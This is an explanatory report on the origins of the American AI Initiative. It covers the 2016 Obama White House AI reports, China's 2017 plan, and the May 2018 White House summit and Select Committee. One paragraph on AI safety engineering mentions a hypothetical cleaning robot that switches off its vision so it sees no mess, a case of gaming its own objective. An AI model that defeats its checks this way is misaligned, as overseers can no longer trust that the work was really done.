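# Origins of the American AI Initiative: the 2018 White House AI summit and the Select Committee

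## What AI plans did the Trump administration inherit from the Obama White House?

President Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative, a national strategy for artificial intelligence, on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The initiative set priorities for federal AI research and for the adoption of AI. It also directed federal agencies to take specific actions, according to *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the administration's progress report on the first year.

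The Obama White House published three reports on AI in late 2016. In October, the National Science and Technology Council released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covered policy, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which covered federally funded research. In December, the Executive Office of the President released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which covered jobs.

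### The offices that coordinate federal science

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, including their place in the federal budget. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body that the White House uses to coordinate science policy across agencies. In 2016 the NSTC had five committees, each overseeing subcommittees and working groups on narrower subjects.

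One of those subcommittees, under the Committee on Technology, runs the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research and carries out parts of a 1991 law on high-performance computing. James Kurose co-chaired NITRD and ran computer science funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF). In *Game Changers*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Kurose (2018) put the NITRD portfolio at more than $4 billion a year across more than 20 departments, agencies and offices.

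Congress appropriates that research money to agencies such as the NSF and the Department of Energy, and the committees of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) consist of officials from those same agencies. They can agree that a field deserves more attention, divide up the work and recommend priorities, but each agency then has to find the money in its own budget. A later NSTC charter assigns its committees to plan, coordinate and advise, and lists no power to spend. Kurose and his NITRD co-chair, Bryan Biegel, wrote in their cover letter to the 2016 research plan that agencies would go on setting priorities to suit their own missions, legal authorities and budgets. An NSTC plan therefore works only as long as the agencies, and the White House officials who review their budgets, choose to follow it.

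### How the White House made the 2016 reports

In early May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee) and a series of public workshops. Felten wrote that AI "carries some risk and presents complex policy challenges", as quoted in R&D World's *Artificial Intelligence Goes to Washington*. He co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Twenty departments and agencies joined, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, as did seven White House offices.

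In a 2017 slide presentation, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, Garris dated the subcommittee's charter to 6 May 2016 and listed seven functions. The subcommittee was to advise the White House on federal AI work, coordinate the government's use of AI and help NITRD coordinate research. It was also to publish a strategic plan for unclassified research and report on progress in government and industry.

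OSTP co-hosted five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, one more than it had planned. The first, in Seattle, covered law and governance. Later workshops covered AI for social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York. Stanford University hosted the additional event in Palo Alto. In late June, OSTP also invited public comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The office received 161 responses and published them in September.

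The MLAI Subcommittee wrote the policy report. On 15 June it instructed NITRD to write the research plan, and NITRD set up a task force under Lynne Parker of the NSF and Jason Matheny, the director of the intelligence agencies' research funding arm. Staff from OSTP and the White House economic and budget offices wrote the jobs report. The White House timed the two October documents to coincide with a science conference in Pittsburgh, and the research plan got less press coverage than the policy report, according to the Computing Research Association's *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016).

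### The October policy report

The policy report contains 23 recommendations. Under Recommendation 10, the MLAI Subcommittee was to monitor developments in AI and report regularly to senior administration leaders, especially on milestones. Researchers at the workshops had described three kinds of milestone that might indicate progress toward general AI, meaning a system as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The first was a single system that could handle broad and loosely structured work, such as all the routine cleaning of a house. The second was one method replacing several that each suited a different use. The third was a solution to a specific technical problem such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another.

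In Recommendation 11, a single sentence, the National Science and Technology Council advised the government to monitor the state of AI in other countries, again watching for milestones. The council wanted early warning of changes abroad that might call for changes in American policy. In Recommendation 20, it asked for a government-wide strategy on international engagement and a list of topics that needed it. The council listed Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy as partners in AI talks so far. It did not include China, and the surrounding discussion is mostly about cooperation.

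Recommendation 13 called for giving priority to basic and long-term research and for steadily increasing both federal and private research spending, but it didn't specify an amount. The standard economic argument for this is that companies do too little basic research because the company that pays for it bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. The council cited estimates that actual research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth.

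Under Recommendation 16, agencies that use AI to make or help make consequential decisions about individuals should take extra care that the systems work and are fair, and should test them against evidence. Workshop speakers had often cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found signs of racial bias in the risk scores that some American judges used. The council added that a system can be biased even if its programmers are not. For instance, one that learns to flag unusual first names as fake will make more mistakes about a small ethnic group because fewer people share that group's names.

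The council addressed recommendation 19, on AI safety engineering, to AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies, and made no federal agency responsible for it. The council's discussion drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues whose main example is an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess. The council wanted AI to move from craft and intuition towards established theory and rigorous methods, as aviation and other older branches of engineering had.

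OSTP's director, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, opened the policy report by forecasting that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence equal to that of humans within 20 years. That was confident even in 2016, since the same report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Holdren and Smith, with three co-signers, repeated the forecast in the cover letter to the December report but left out the word "very". The forecast could still prove right, but in 2026, halfway through the period, it looks far too confident. AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

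The council concluded, partly from this forecast, that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy". It also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the later ones. That left the milestone reports as the main provision in case the forecast was wrong, and they depended on one subcommittee.

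### The research plan and the jobs report

The 2016 research plan was meant to steer federal money towards work that industry was unlikely to fund. It has seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
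5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the need for AI researchers.

The National Science and Technology Council's plan ends with two recommendations. The first was to develop a framework for putting strategies 1 to 6 into practice, so that agencies could spot scientific opportunities and coordinate their spending. The second was to study how the country could create and sustain a healthy AI research workforce. According to a footnote in the plan, several NITRD working groups touched on AI, but none had the specific job of coordinating AI research across agencies.

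The jobs report came out on 20 December 2016, a month before Trump took office. Its main finding was that automation most threatened the jobs of lower-paid, lower-skilled and less-educated workers. Studies consistently found this, although their estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two varied widely, from 9 to 47 percent. Automation would also lower these workers' wages and increase inequality. For comparison, the Executive Office of the President noted that about 6 percent of American jobs already disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more are created.

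The advice was to invest in AI, educate and train people for the jobs of the future, and help workers through the transition. Help for workers included stronger unemployment insurance, more bargaining power and new programs such as wage insurance. In an online summary of the same title, the White House (2016) conceded that AI might have no large new effect on the economy, or might cause a much bigger shock. Either way, according to the full report, the response would be a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

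### What survived January 2017

The three reports did not bind the Trump administration. They were advice from Obama's staff, and no statute or executive order backed their recommendations. OSTP and NITRD were based on acts of Congress and the NSTC on a 1993 executive order, so all three continued under the new president. The MLAI Subcommittee had only its charter as a basis for its work.

According to Garris, the charter ran until 31 July 2017. End dates were not unusual. The NSTC's later charter sets one for every committee and subcommittee it lists, and the White House can renew them. Felten was no longer listed as a co-chair, but Garris was, joined by Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. The slides still mark OSTP as a co-chair but name nobody from it. The subcommittee therefore seems to have had no visible leader inside the White House at that point, although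 Garris still listed carrying out the research plan's recommendations among its tasks.

The public record doesn't show what the subcommittee did between January 2017 and spring 2018. It contains no subcommittee report from that period, no updated list of milestones and no notice that the charter had been renewed. Kurose came closest to describing its work in March 2018, when he told Congress that the NSF had "actively participated" in the subcommittee since spring 2016. His wording suggests that the subcommittee still existed, but the only product he mentioned was the 2016 research plan.

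Reports of the MLAI Subcommittee's revival in June 2018 do not show whether it had lapsed. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) described the members of a new Select Committee on AI, a group of senior federal officials, as "establishing" both the MLAI and NITRD subcommittees at their first meeting. But NITRD had existed for years, so the word is weak evidence that MLAI had lapsed. NITRD called the MLAI Subcommittee "recently reconstituted", which is better evidence of a break, though it could also describe a new charter and new members for a group that had never fully stopped meeting. Most likely, the subcommittee became less active after the Obama appointees left. It is unknown whether anyone in the Trump White House received the milestone reports that recommendation 10 called for.

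The research plan fared better, probably because of the people who looked after it. Kurose had signed its cover letter in 2016 and was still co-chairing NITRD in 2018, when he described it to Congress as a "recent" plan and referred to it in describing the NSF's AI work. He also told the committee that this work fitted the Trump administration's research budget priorities and its December 2017 National Security Strategy. An agency could follow both the old plan and the new president's priorities because the plan's call for long-term AI research did not conflict with those priorities.

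On 27 June 2018, OSTP and the Select Committee approved a NITRD working group for AI research, filling the gap noted in a footnote to the 2016 plan 20 months earlier. NITRD said the decision carried out one of the plan's recommendations. By the end of November, the working group was responsible for drafting an updated version of the plan, according to the Select Committee on AI's *AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018).

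No one was similarly responsible for the broader policy recommendations, but they had readers in Congress. In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) urged the administration to build on all three reports and to make sure that agencies were implementing their recommendations, which implies some doubt about whether this was happening. Will Hurd, a Republican, chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, and Robin Kelly was its senior Democrat. Following the policy report, they also wrote that regulators should first ask whether existing rules already cover a risk from AI, and that agencies using AI for consequential decisions about people should make sure the algorithms are accountable and open to inspection.

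## How much did China's 2017 plan push Washington to act?

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, six months after Trump took office. Over the following year, American technologists, former officials and the defense secretary cited China's ambitions as a reason for the United States to adopt its own AI strategy. The White House's motives are harder to establish, because it explained its actions by citing coordination and American leadership in general.

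### What the State Council planned

Four China specialists translated the plan within two weeks, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) contains their text. The State Council set three deadlines, each with a minimum size for the core AI industry and another for related industries. The amounts are in renminbi (RMB), China's currency.

| Deadline | Main goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
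|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion RMB | 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies | 400 billion RMB | 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion RMB | 10 trillion RMB |

The plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. After meeting the 2020 target, the industry would have to grow about 21 percent a year to reach it.

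In the plan, the State Council ranked China second in the world in scientific papers and patents and claimed a lead in voice and image recognition. But it also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lagged in high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

The plan covers law, ethics and safety at greater length than its reputation suggests. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", with a first set of laws and ethical norms in place by 2025. It called for research into who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI is involved, and for a system that makes AI traceable and its makers accountable. Regulators were to supervise both the design of AI systems and their use. The State Council also expected AI to track changes in the public's thinking and mood, to help maintain social stability.

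China's 2017 plan put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of the major research projects and of a new office to carry out the plan. The ministry opened that office in November 2017, and at least 15 government bodies took part, according to *China's AI Agenda Advances*, an article by Elsa Kania in The Diplomat. Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was one of the plan's four translators. By early 2018, as many as 19 Chinese cities and provinces may also have been working on AI policies.

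### Did China copy the Obama reports?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go. Experts had thought this was at least a decade away. Kania wrote that the match seemed to have helped persuade Chinese leaders to commission a plan, and that people had called it China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. She also pointed to causes inside China. In 2015 Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, had proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project, and Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had led research on an AI strategy.

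AlphaGo's later defeat of Ke Jie, a Chinese champion, is a less likely cause of China's plan. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, described the match as galvanizing for China and noted that the government released its plan less than two months afterwards. But according to Kania, by July 2016 the central authorities had approved the drafting of a plan. The match could only have added to interest in a plan that officials had been preparing for months.

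On 8 September 2017, Foreign Policy's opinion article *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) brought the idea that China had taken its plan from Washington to a wide audience. The article began with the Obama White House's three reports. The New York Times repeated the comparison in February 2018 in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (full text on News Sniffer). Its reporter found the plan "remarkably similar" to the reports, and Kania told the newspaper that American policies were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

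All seven strategies in the 2016 research plan have a counterpart in the Chinese text, but this is weak evidence of copying, since almost any government that wanted more AI research would arrive at a similar list.

The two governments differed in what they meant to do with the research. The State Council planned for a whole industry, with revenue targets and a date for leading the world, neither of which the Obama White House had set. It also encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign ones and wanted civilian advances used in military command and equipment.

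Kania's own timeline also counts against the stronger version of the claim. If the authorities approved the drafting by July 2016, they did so about three months before the first Obama report came out, so the reports can't have prompted that decision. Chinese officials may have known the reports were coming, since OSTP had been holding public workshops since May. The drafters then had until July 2017 to borrow from the reports. The State Council did cite foreign competition as a motive, writing that the major developed countries were issuing AI plans and trying to seize the initiative. Most likely, the American reports made the Chinese plan more urgent and supplied some of its content, but China already had reasons and proposals of its own.

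### Three readings of the plan

The translators disagreed about how seriously to take China's 2017 plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three separate readings, published on the same day as the translation.

Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre considered China's plan a product of central planning and "not a moonshot". Unlike the Moon landing, which had a single clear objective, he saw the plan as a long wish list with little on how to achieve it beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He still expected the government to commit considerable resources, but mostly to problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a scheme for world domination.

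Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, and Graham Webster of Yale Law School argued that the plan served the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence and now had a reason to connect AI to nearly all of its other programs. They doubted that the ministry would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers. They thought those companies would probably make China a leader in several uses of AI by 2030 with or without a plan.

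Kania saw the plan as a serious bid for leadership. She acknowledged China's shortages of chips and talent, but she saw a detailed agenda with significant funding and thought the country might overtake the United States. She also gave more weight than the others to the Chinese military, which could draw on civilian research.

These readings are partly compatible, since a ministry can promote itself with a plan that also works. They disagree mainly over how much difference the plan itself would make, and later events have not settled that. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, by then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told senators that the United States had held a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 but that the gap "had begun to close significantly" by 2024. Kratsios was promoting a new Trump plan and had a political reason to place the decline in the Biden years.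 But American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy, also treats China as America's only peer competitor in AI. That is roughly where the State Council wanted China to be by 2025. Kania's forecast has held up well so far, but so has Triolo and Webster's, because Chinese companies might have come this far without the plan.

### The reaction in the United States

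American officials were worried about foreign AI before China published its plan. The Obama reports had noted that Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on deep learning, the main technique behind recent progress, than Americans were. In April 2017 the deputy defense secretary set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), he cited the need to stay ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

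The plan gave Americans who feared losing an AI race a specific document to cite. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces those fears to the plan's release. One of its examples is a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which a think tank and Booz Allen, a defense contractor with a commercial interest in the article's conclusion, described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

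In December 2017 the White House included AI in its National Security Strategy, which sets out a president's view of threats and priorities. According to C4ISRNET (2018), the strategy described AI as an emerging technology "critical to economic growth and security" and the field as progressing rapidly, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". The quoted passages are about the technology, not any rival. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at Kania's think tank, welcomed the prospect that the Pentagon's strategy would also mention AI. But C4ISRNET found it unclear how the administration meant to advance the technology.

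This uncertainty drew public complaints in the New York Times article of February 2018. Tim Hwang, who ran a fund for research on AI ethics, said that people were "still waiting on the White House to provide some direction". Jack Clark, then in charge of policy at the AI company OpenAI, saw many small government projects but no central strategy. Thomas Kalil, a former Obama official, objected to a proposed 15 percent cut in federal research funding, which he found especially worrying because China had made AI a priority.

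Kratsios, the deputy US chief technology officer, was running OSTP because Trump had not nominated a director. He replied that AI had been a priority "since Day 1", and that the agencies did most of the policy work while the White House brought them together. According to News Sniffer's copy of the article, he also met with an Obama-era committee that coordinated AI policy. This was probably the MLAI Subcommittee, so the group was apparently still active in early 2018.

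The two sides disagreed about how much the government was spending on AI. The administration said federal AI spending was $3 billion in 2017, compared with about $1 billion in 2015 under Obama, but conceded that the figures were not comparable. In July 2018 Kratsios put spending on unclassified research at about $1.5 billion a year.

The critics were right that the White House had published no AI strategy. But many of them wanted larger research budgets regardless of what China did, and several had worked for Obama, so China's plan was a useful argument for them. American readers also got much of their information about the plan from a small group. Kania helped translate it, wrote one of the first analyses, and was the China expert quoted by both The New York Times and the news site Nextgov. The analysis and the news stories were therefore not independent confirmations of the threat, though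 Kania may still have been right, and she herself warned against hype.

Critics also mentioned countries other than China. Canada had committed $125 million, partly to attract researchers, and South Korea almost $1 billion. O'Brien (2018), in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that in April 2018 the European Commission called for at least $24 billion of public and private investment through 2020, and that the leaders of France and Britain were promising money together with ethical guidelines. Naveen Rao of the chipmaker Intel told O'Brien that America's lead had "happened organically" while other countries were now getting organized. Canada's appeal to researchers was a different problem from China's ambition, and a research strategy alone would not have fixed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist at Google, had moved back to Toronto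 and taken on an Iranian researcher who could not get an American visa.

### Did the White House act because of China?

On 10 May 2018 Kratsios opened a White House summit on AI and announced the Select Committee. A critic wrote in The Week's *Trump is MIA on AI* that Trump had apparently not mentioned AI in public as president. O'Brien, reporting from the summit, mentioned China's goal of global leadership and wrote that the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, had recently described China as a "leading competitor" in military AI.

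Kratsios was less direct. He told the audience that America had more AI start-ups than any other country, "nearly double our closest competitor", but did not name the competitor. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) gives the official reason for the new committee, which was that agencies were spending billions of dollars on AI and would get a better return if they coordinated. It lists continued American leadership as a second aim, which fits both a response to China and the administration's general promise to put America first.

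His silence doesn't prove that China was unimportant to him, because officials often avoid naming a rival for diplomatic reasons. He came closer to naming one two months later at the US Chamber of Commerce, where he contrasted the American mix of public money, private companies and universities with the "top-down, industrial approach" of more authoritarian governments (Nextgov, *White House Official*, 2018). By then he clearly had competition with such countries in mind, but he made the remark after the summit and used it to defend existing policy.

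The Pentagon was much more explicit. In May 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis sent Trump a memo urging him to create a national AI strategy. Mattis argued that the United States was not keeping pace with China and asked for a presidential commission that could inspire an effort by the whole country, according to VentureBeat (2018), which summarized a New York Times report from that August. The memo is the best evidence that China led a senior member of the administration to ask for a strategy. But Mattis apparently wrote it weeks after the White House announced the Select Committee, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also places it after the announcement, so it cannot explain the committee's creation. It might have contributed to the February 2019 order, but neither outlet reported any response from Trump.

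The case that China's plan pushed the White House itself to act rests mostly on the sequence of events. The month after China released its plan, Kratsios and the budget director told agencies to give priority to machine learning. The National Security Strategy followed in December, the summit in May and the order nine months after that. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding* concluded that the order "clearly represents" a response to Beijing, though it acknowledged that the order did not mention China directly. The inference is reasonable, but it is a journalist's reading, not testimony from the people who wrote the order. Internal OSTP papers from early 2018, such as the proposal for the Select Committee, would be much better evidence.

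China's plan probably influenced the White House, mainly by making the lack of a US strategy embarrassing. Euronews (2019) reported that the plan had caused anxiety in the United States while the Trump White House was silent, and Kratsios had been answering criticism of that silence since at least February 2018. There is less evidence that China changed what the administration was willing to spend. The Chinese city of Tianjin alone had announced a $16 billion fund for its AI industry, but the February 2019 executive order contained no new money for research.

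## What did Michael Kratsios's office do, and what was the May 2018 summit for?

Michael Kratsios joined OSTP in 2017 as deputy US chief technology officer. He had been a Wall Street analyst and then chief of staff at an investment firm run by Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who supported Trump's campaign. OSTP had no director, so Kratsios signed papers a director would normally sign. Four assistant posts were also empty in February 2018, according to News Sniffer's copy of a New York Times article from that month. Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist and Trump's choice for director, did not have his Senate hearing until 23 August 2018, three months after the summit.

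Kratsios returned in 2025 as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and his position on regulation has hardly changed. That September his office published *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (*OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, 2025) called this "precisely the wrong question" because they thought the public wanted more safeguards.

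### The budget memo and the "first in history" claims

The White House usually tells agencies each summer which kinds of research to favour in their budget requests. Mick Mulvaney, the budget director, and Kratsios signed the Trump administration's first such memo, *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017), which came out on 17 August 2017. It set five priorities: military superiority, security, prosperity, energy dominance and health. Under prosperity it named six emerging technologies, including machine learning, autonomous systems and quantum computing, but the memo never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

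The memo offered agencies no extra money. Mulvaney and Kratsios wanted research investments to be "budget neutral", so an agency could spend more on machine learning only by spending less on something else. They also told agencies to focus on basic research and leave later development to industry. Thomas (2017), in *White House Releases R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*, called the memo the administration's first full summary of its science policy. He noted that it left out climate change, which the Bush and Obama administrations had both included.

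At the summit Kratsios said that the memo had given priority to autonomous systems, machine learning and quantum computing "for the first time in history". Two earlier memos support his claim, since neither mentioned machine learning, AI or quantum computing. Deese and Holdren (2014), in *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2016 Budget*, and Holdren (2015), in *Multi-Agency Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2017 Budget*, asked agencies to favour robotics, large data sets and cyber-physical systems (machines that software monitors and controls). But robotics overlaps considerably with autonomous systems, and Obama's staff wrote both memos before AlphaGo's victory and the 2016 reports made AI a prominent subject in Washington. Any administration writing a memo in 2017 would probably have included machine learning.

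In a fact sheet for the summit, the White House also called Trump's fiscal 2019 budget request, published in February 2018, the first to designate both AI and "autonomous and unmanned systems" as research priorities. The request's research chapter, the White House's *Research and Development* (2018), has a section on AI and high-performance computing, but it gives no amount for AI. The only sum in the section is $811 million for an Energy Department computing program known mostly for its supercomputers.

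The claim about autonomous systems is weaker. Obama's last budget request had a research chapter with the same title, and in it the White House proposed $200 million for safety research to speed up the development of autonomous vehicles. Trump's request listed four sums, totaling about $184 million, for research on drones and automated or connected vehicles.

OSTP also worked on AI with other governments. It led the American delegations to meetings of G7 technology ministers in 2017 and 2018, and in March 2018 it negotiated a ministers' statement on AI that recognised the technology's importance for economic growth and supported efforts to increase public trust in it. By June, Kurose, who had signed the cover letter to the 2016 research plan, was OSTP's assistant director for AI, according to the title slide of Kurose's *A perspective on Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*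 (2018).

### Had spending on AI research grown by 40 percent?

According to the fact sheet, federal spending on unclassified research into "AI and related technologies" had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. The fact sheet did not give the amounts or an end year. The Obama White House's October 2016 policy report described the research in almost the same words and put 2015 spending at $1.1 billion. A 40 percent increase would bring that to $1.54 billion, close to the figure of about $1.5 billion that Kratsios gave two months after the summit.

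Some of the growth took place under Obama. The policy report estimated spending of $1.2 billion for 2016, so $100 million of the increase, or a little under a quarter, came before Trump took office. Trump's term also began almost four months into fiscal 2017.

Kratsios's own speech does not fit the 40 percent claim well. He told the summit that the government had spent "billions" on unclassified AI research in 2017, and the administration had given The New York Times a figure of $3 billion for that year. An increase from $1.1 billion to $3 billion would be growth of more than 170 percent. The most likely explanation is that officials were counting different things, since so much computing research has some connection to AI.

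Nobody outside the government could have settled in 2018 how much it was spending on AI. Federal News Network reported that the first agency-by-agency count of non-defense AI research spending, released in September 2019, came to almost $1 billion. Bloomberg Government had added up unclassified AI contracts instead and reached a much lower total.

| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
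| 2015 | $1.1 billion | Unclassified AI-related research, according to the 2016 policy report |
| 2016 (estimate) | $1.2 billion | The same |
| 2017 | $3 billion | Federal AI spending, according to the Trump administration |
| Fiscal 2018 | $592 million | Unclassified AI contracts, according to Bloomberg Government |
| Fiscal 2020 (request) | Almost $1 billion | Non-defense AI research, according to Federal News Network |

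The 40 percent claim is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence that the Trump administration had increased AI research. In its fiscal 2019 budget request, the administration proposed cutting basic research across the government by 21 percent. It identified the National Science Foundation as the place for basic research on AI, but proposed cutting the foundation's research budget by 31 percent. It also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by 27 percent and raising the Defense Department's research budget by 31 percent.

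The White House's final request was less severe than those cuts suggest. Congress had just raised the limits on federal spending, and the White House attached an addendum with about $12.9 billion more for non-defense research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The addendum would have restored most of the roughly $14.5 billion that the printed request cut from research outside the Defense Department. But the money became available because Congress changed the limits, and the administration had first chosen to cut the agencies that pay for much of the country's academic AI research.

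### Who came to the summit, and what they discussed

The White House held its summit, "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry", on 10 May 2018. More than 100 people attended by invitation. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft sent representatives, as did companies that mainly use AI, including Boeing, Ford, Mastercard, United Airlines and the dairy company Land O'Lakes, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Officials came from the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, Labor, Transportation and the Treasury, as well as the National Science Foundation and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The White House did not admit reporters.

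After Kratsios's opening speech, the participants split into two rounds of smaller sessions. One set covered research, the workforce and regulatory barriers. The other covered uses of AI in five sectors: food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, finance, health care, and transport. In its summary, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy listed four takeaways:

- **Research:** participants looked for stronger partnerships between government, companies and universities.
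- **Workers:** many jobs would change or disappear, so participants discussed science education, apprenticeships and retraining throughout a career.
- **Regulation:** heavy regulation would push innovation overseas. Participants also wanted research with allied countries and better public understanding of AI.
- **Industry:** companies described how they were using AI to help their workers and serve customers.

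None of these commits an agency to do anything by any date. The one firm decision announced that day was to create the Select Committee. Kratsios announced it in his opening speech, before the sessions began, so the discussions can't have led to it.

The summit seems to have had two more modest purposes. It let senior officials hear from companies about their latest work, and it answered the complaint that the White House had no interest in AI. The Department of Energy almost stated the second purpose in *Under Secretary Paul Dabbar Participates in White House Summit* (2018), where it wrote that the event served to show people in the field and the general public the administration's "continued commitment" to emerging technologies.

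### Kratsios's argument

Kratsios began by saying that the United States led in AI, with the most AI researchers, 13 of the 20 best universities for AI and three-quarters of the 100 most promising start-ups. He credited this lead to a free-market approach that combined companies, universities and government, and he wanted to limit government's role in it to a few tasks.

The first was to pay for research. Companies did most of the spending, but he called federal money a necessary part of the system. The government would let companies choose what to study, and would offer them and university researchers things that only it had, such as access to the national laboratories and to large public datasets, released in ways that protected privacy and security.

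Kratsios also said the government had to help workers, because some job losses were "inevitable" and the country could not "sit idle" and hope the market would fix the problem. This was a clear change for the administration, whose treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had said a year earlier that the prospect of AI replacing workers was "not even on my radar screen". Kratsios pointed to apprenticeships, a proposal to let workers use federal student grants for short retraining courses, and $200 million a year for science and computing education.

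Beyond that, Kratsios argued, the most useful thing government could do was often to "get out of the way". He said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". Nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off, he said, or cut the lines before Alexander Graham Bell made a telephone call. Drones were already delivering medicine in Africa, but because of American rules, "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh". He said most of AI's benefits and problems were still unknown, but he did not see this as a reason to intervene early.

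Kratsios's drone example is his best, because it identifies a particular rule and a benefit it prevented. His historical examples are weaker. Congress regulated civil aviation in 1926, and airlines became much safer over the following decades. The Wright brothers' example supports waiting before regulating, but Kratsios did not say what evidence would show that the wait should end. He was also selective about uncertainty, considering job losses likely enough to prepare for but other harms too speculative. One defence of this is that a retraining program does little damage if the forecast is wrong, whereas a bad rule can hold back a whole industry.

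The Obama White House had also cited aviation, but for the opposite purpose. Its policy report described aircraft engineering as a mature safety discipline that AI should learn from. Kratsios did not discuss AI safety engineering, and he mentioned safety mainly as something AI would improve for workers.

Kratsios did not address fairness either. The 2016 report had recommended that agencies test any system that helped make important decisions about individuals. Kratsios praised a government pilot project that reduced the need for auditors by using AI to predict whether regulations were being followed, but he did not say how anyone would check its predictions for errors or bias. Agencies could still fund research on ethics and safety, because the 2016 research plan included strategies on both and remained in effect, but the administration's main public statement on AI did not encourage them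 to do so.

### How people received it

Many of the executives had wanted more attention from the White House and were pleased to get it. Dean Garfield, head of a technology trade group, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that it was "better late than never". He and other participants liked the plans to ease rules on drones and self-driving cars. Ian Buck of the chipmaker Nvidia welcomed the promise of more government data. University leaders had been asking for more basic research, which was harder to reconcile with the budget request.

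The sharpest critics had worked for Obama. John Holdren, OSTP's former director, thought the late start reflected a wider lack of commitment to technology, and pointed out that his old job was still vacant. Robert Seamans, a former White House economist, called the period before the summit "a huge missed opportunity". He wanted officials to discuss the effects on consumers and workers and to make sure that a few large companies did not control the technology and its data, though he did not want a centralised plan like China's.

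Holdren and Seamans had an obvious interest in comparing Trump unfavourably with their own administration, but Garfield agreed with them about the delay, and so did James Pethokoukis of the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Writing in The Week, Pethokoukis advised the White House to "dig up" Obama's 2016 plan and joked that nobody should tell Trump where the ideas had come from. The criticism is hard to dispute, because Trump had been president for almost 16 months and the 2016 reports had been available throughout.

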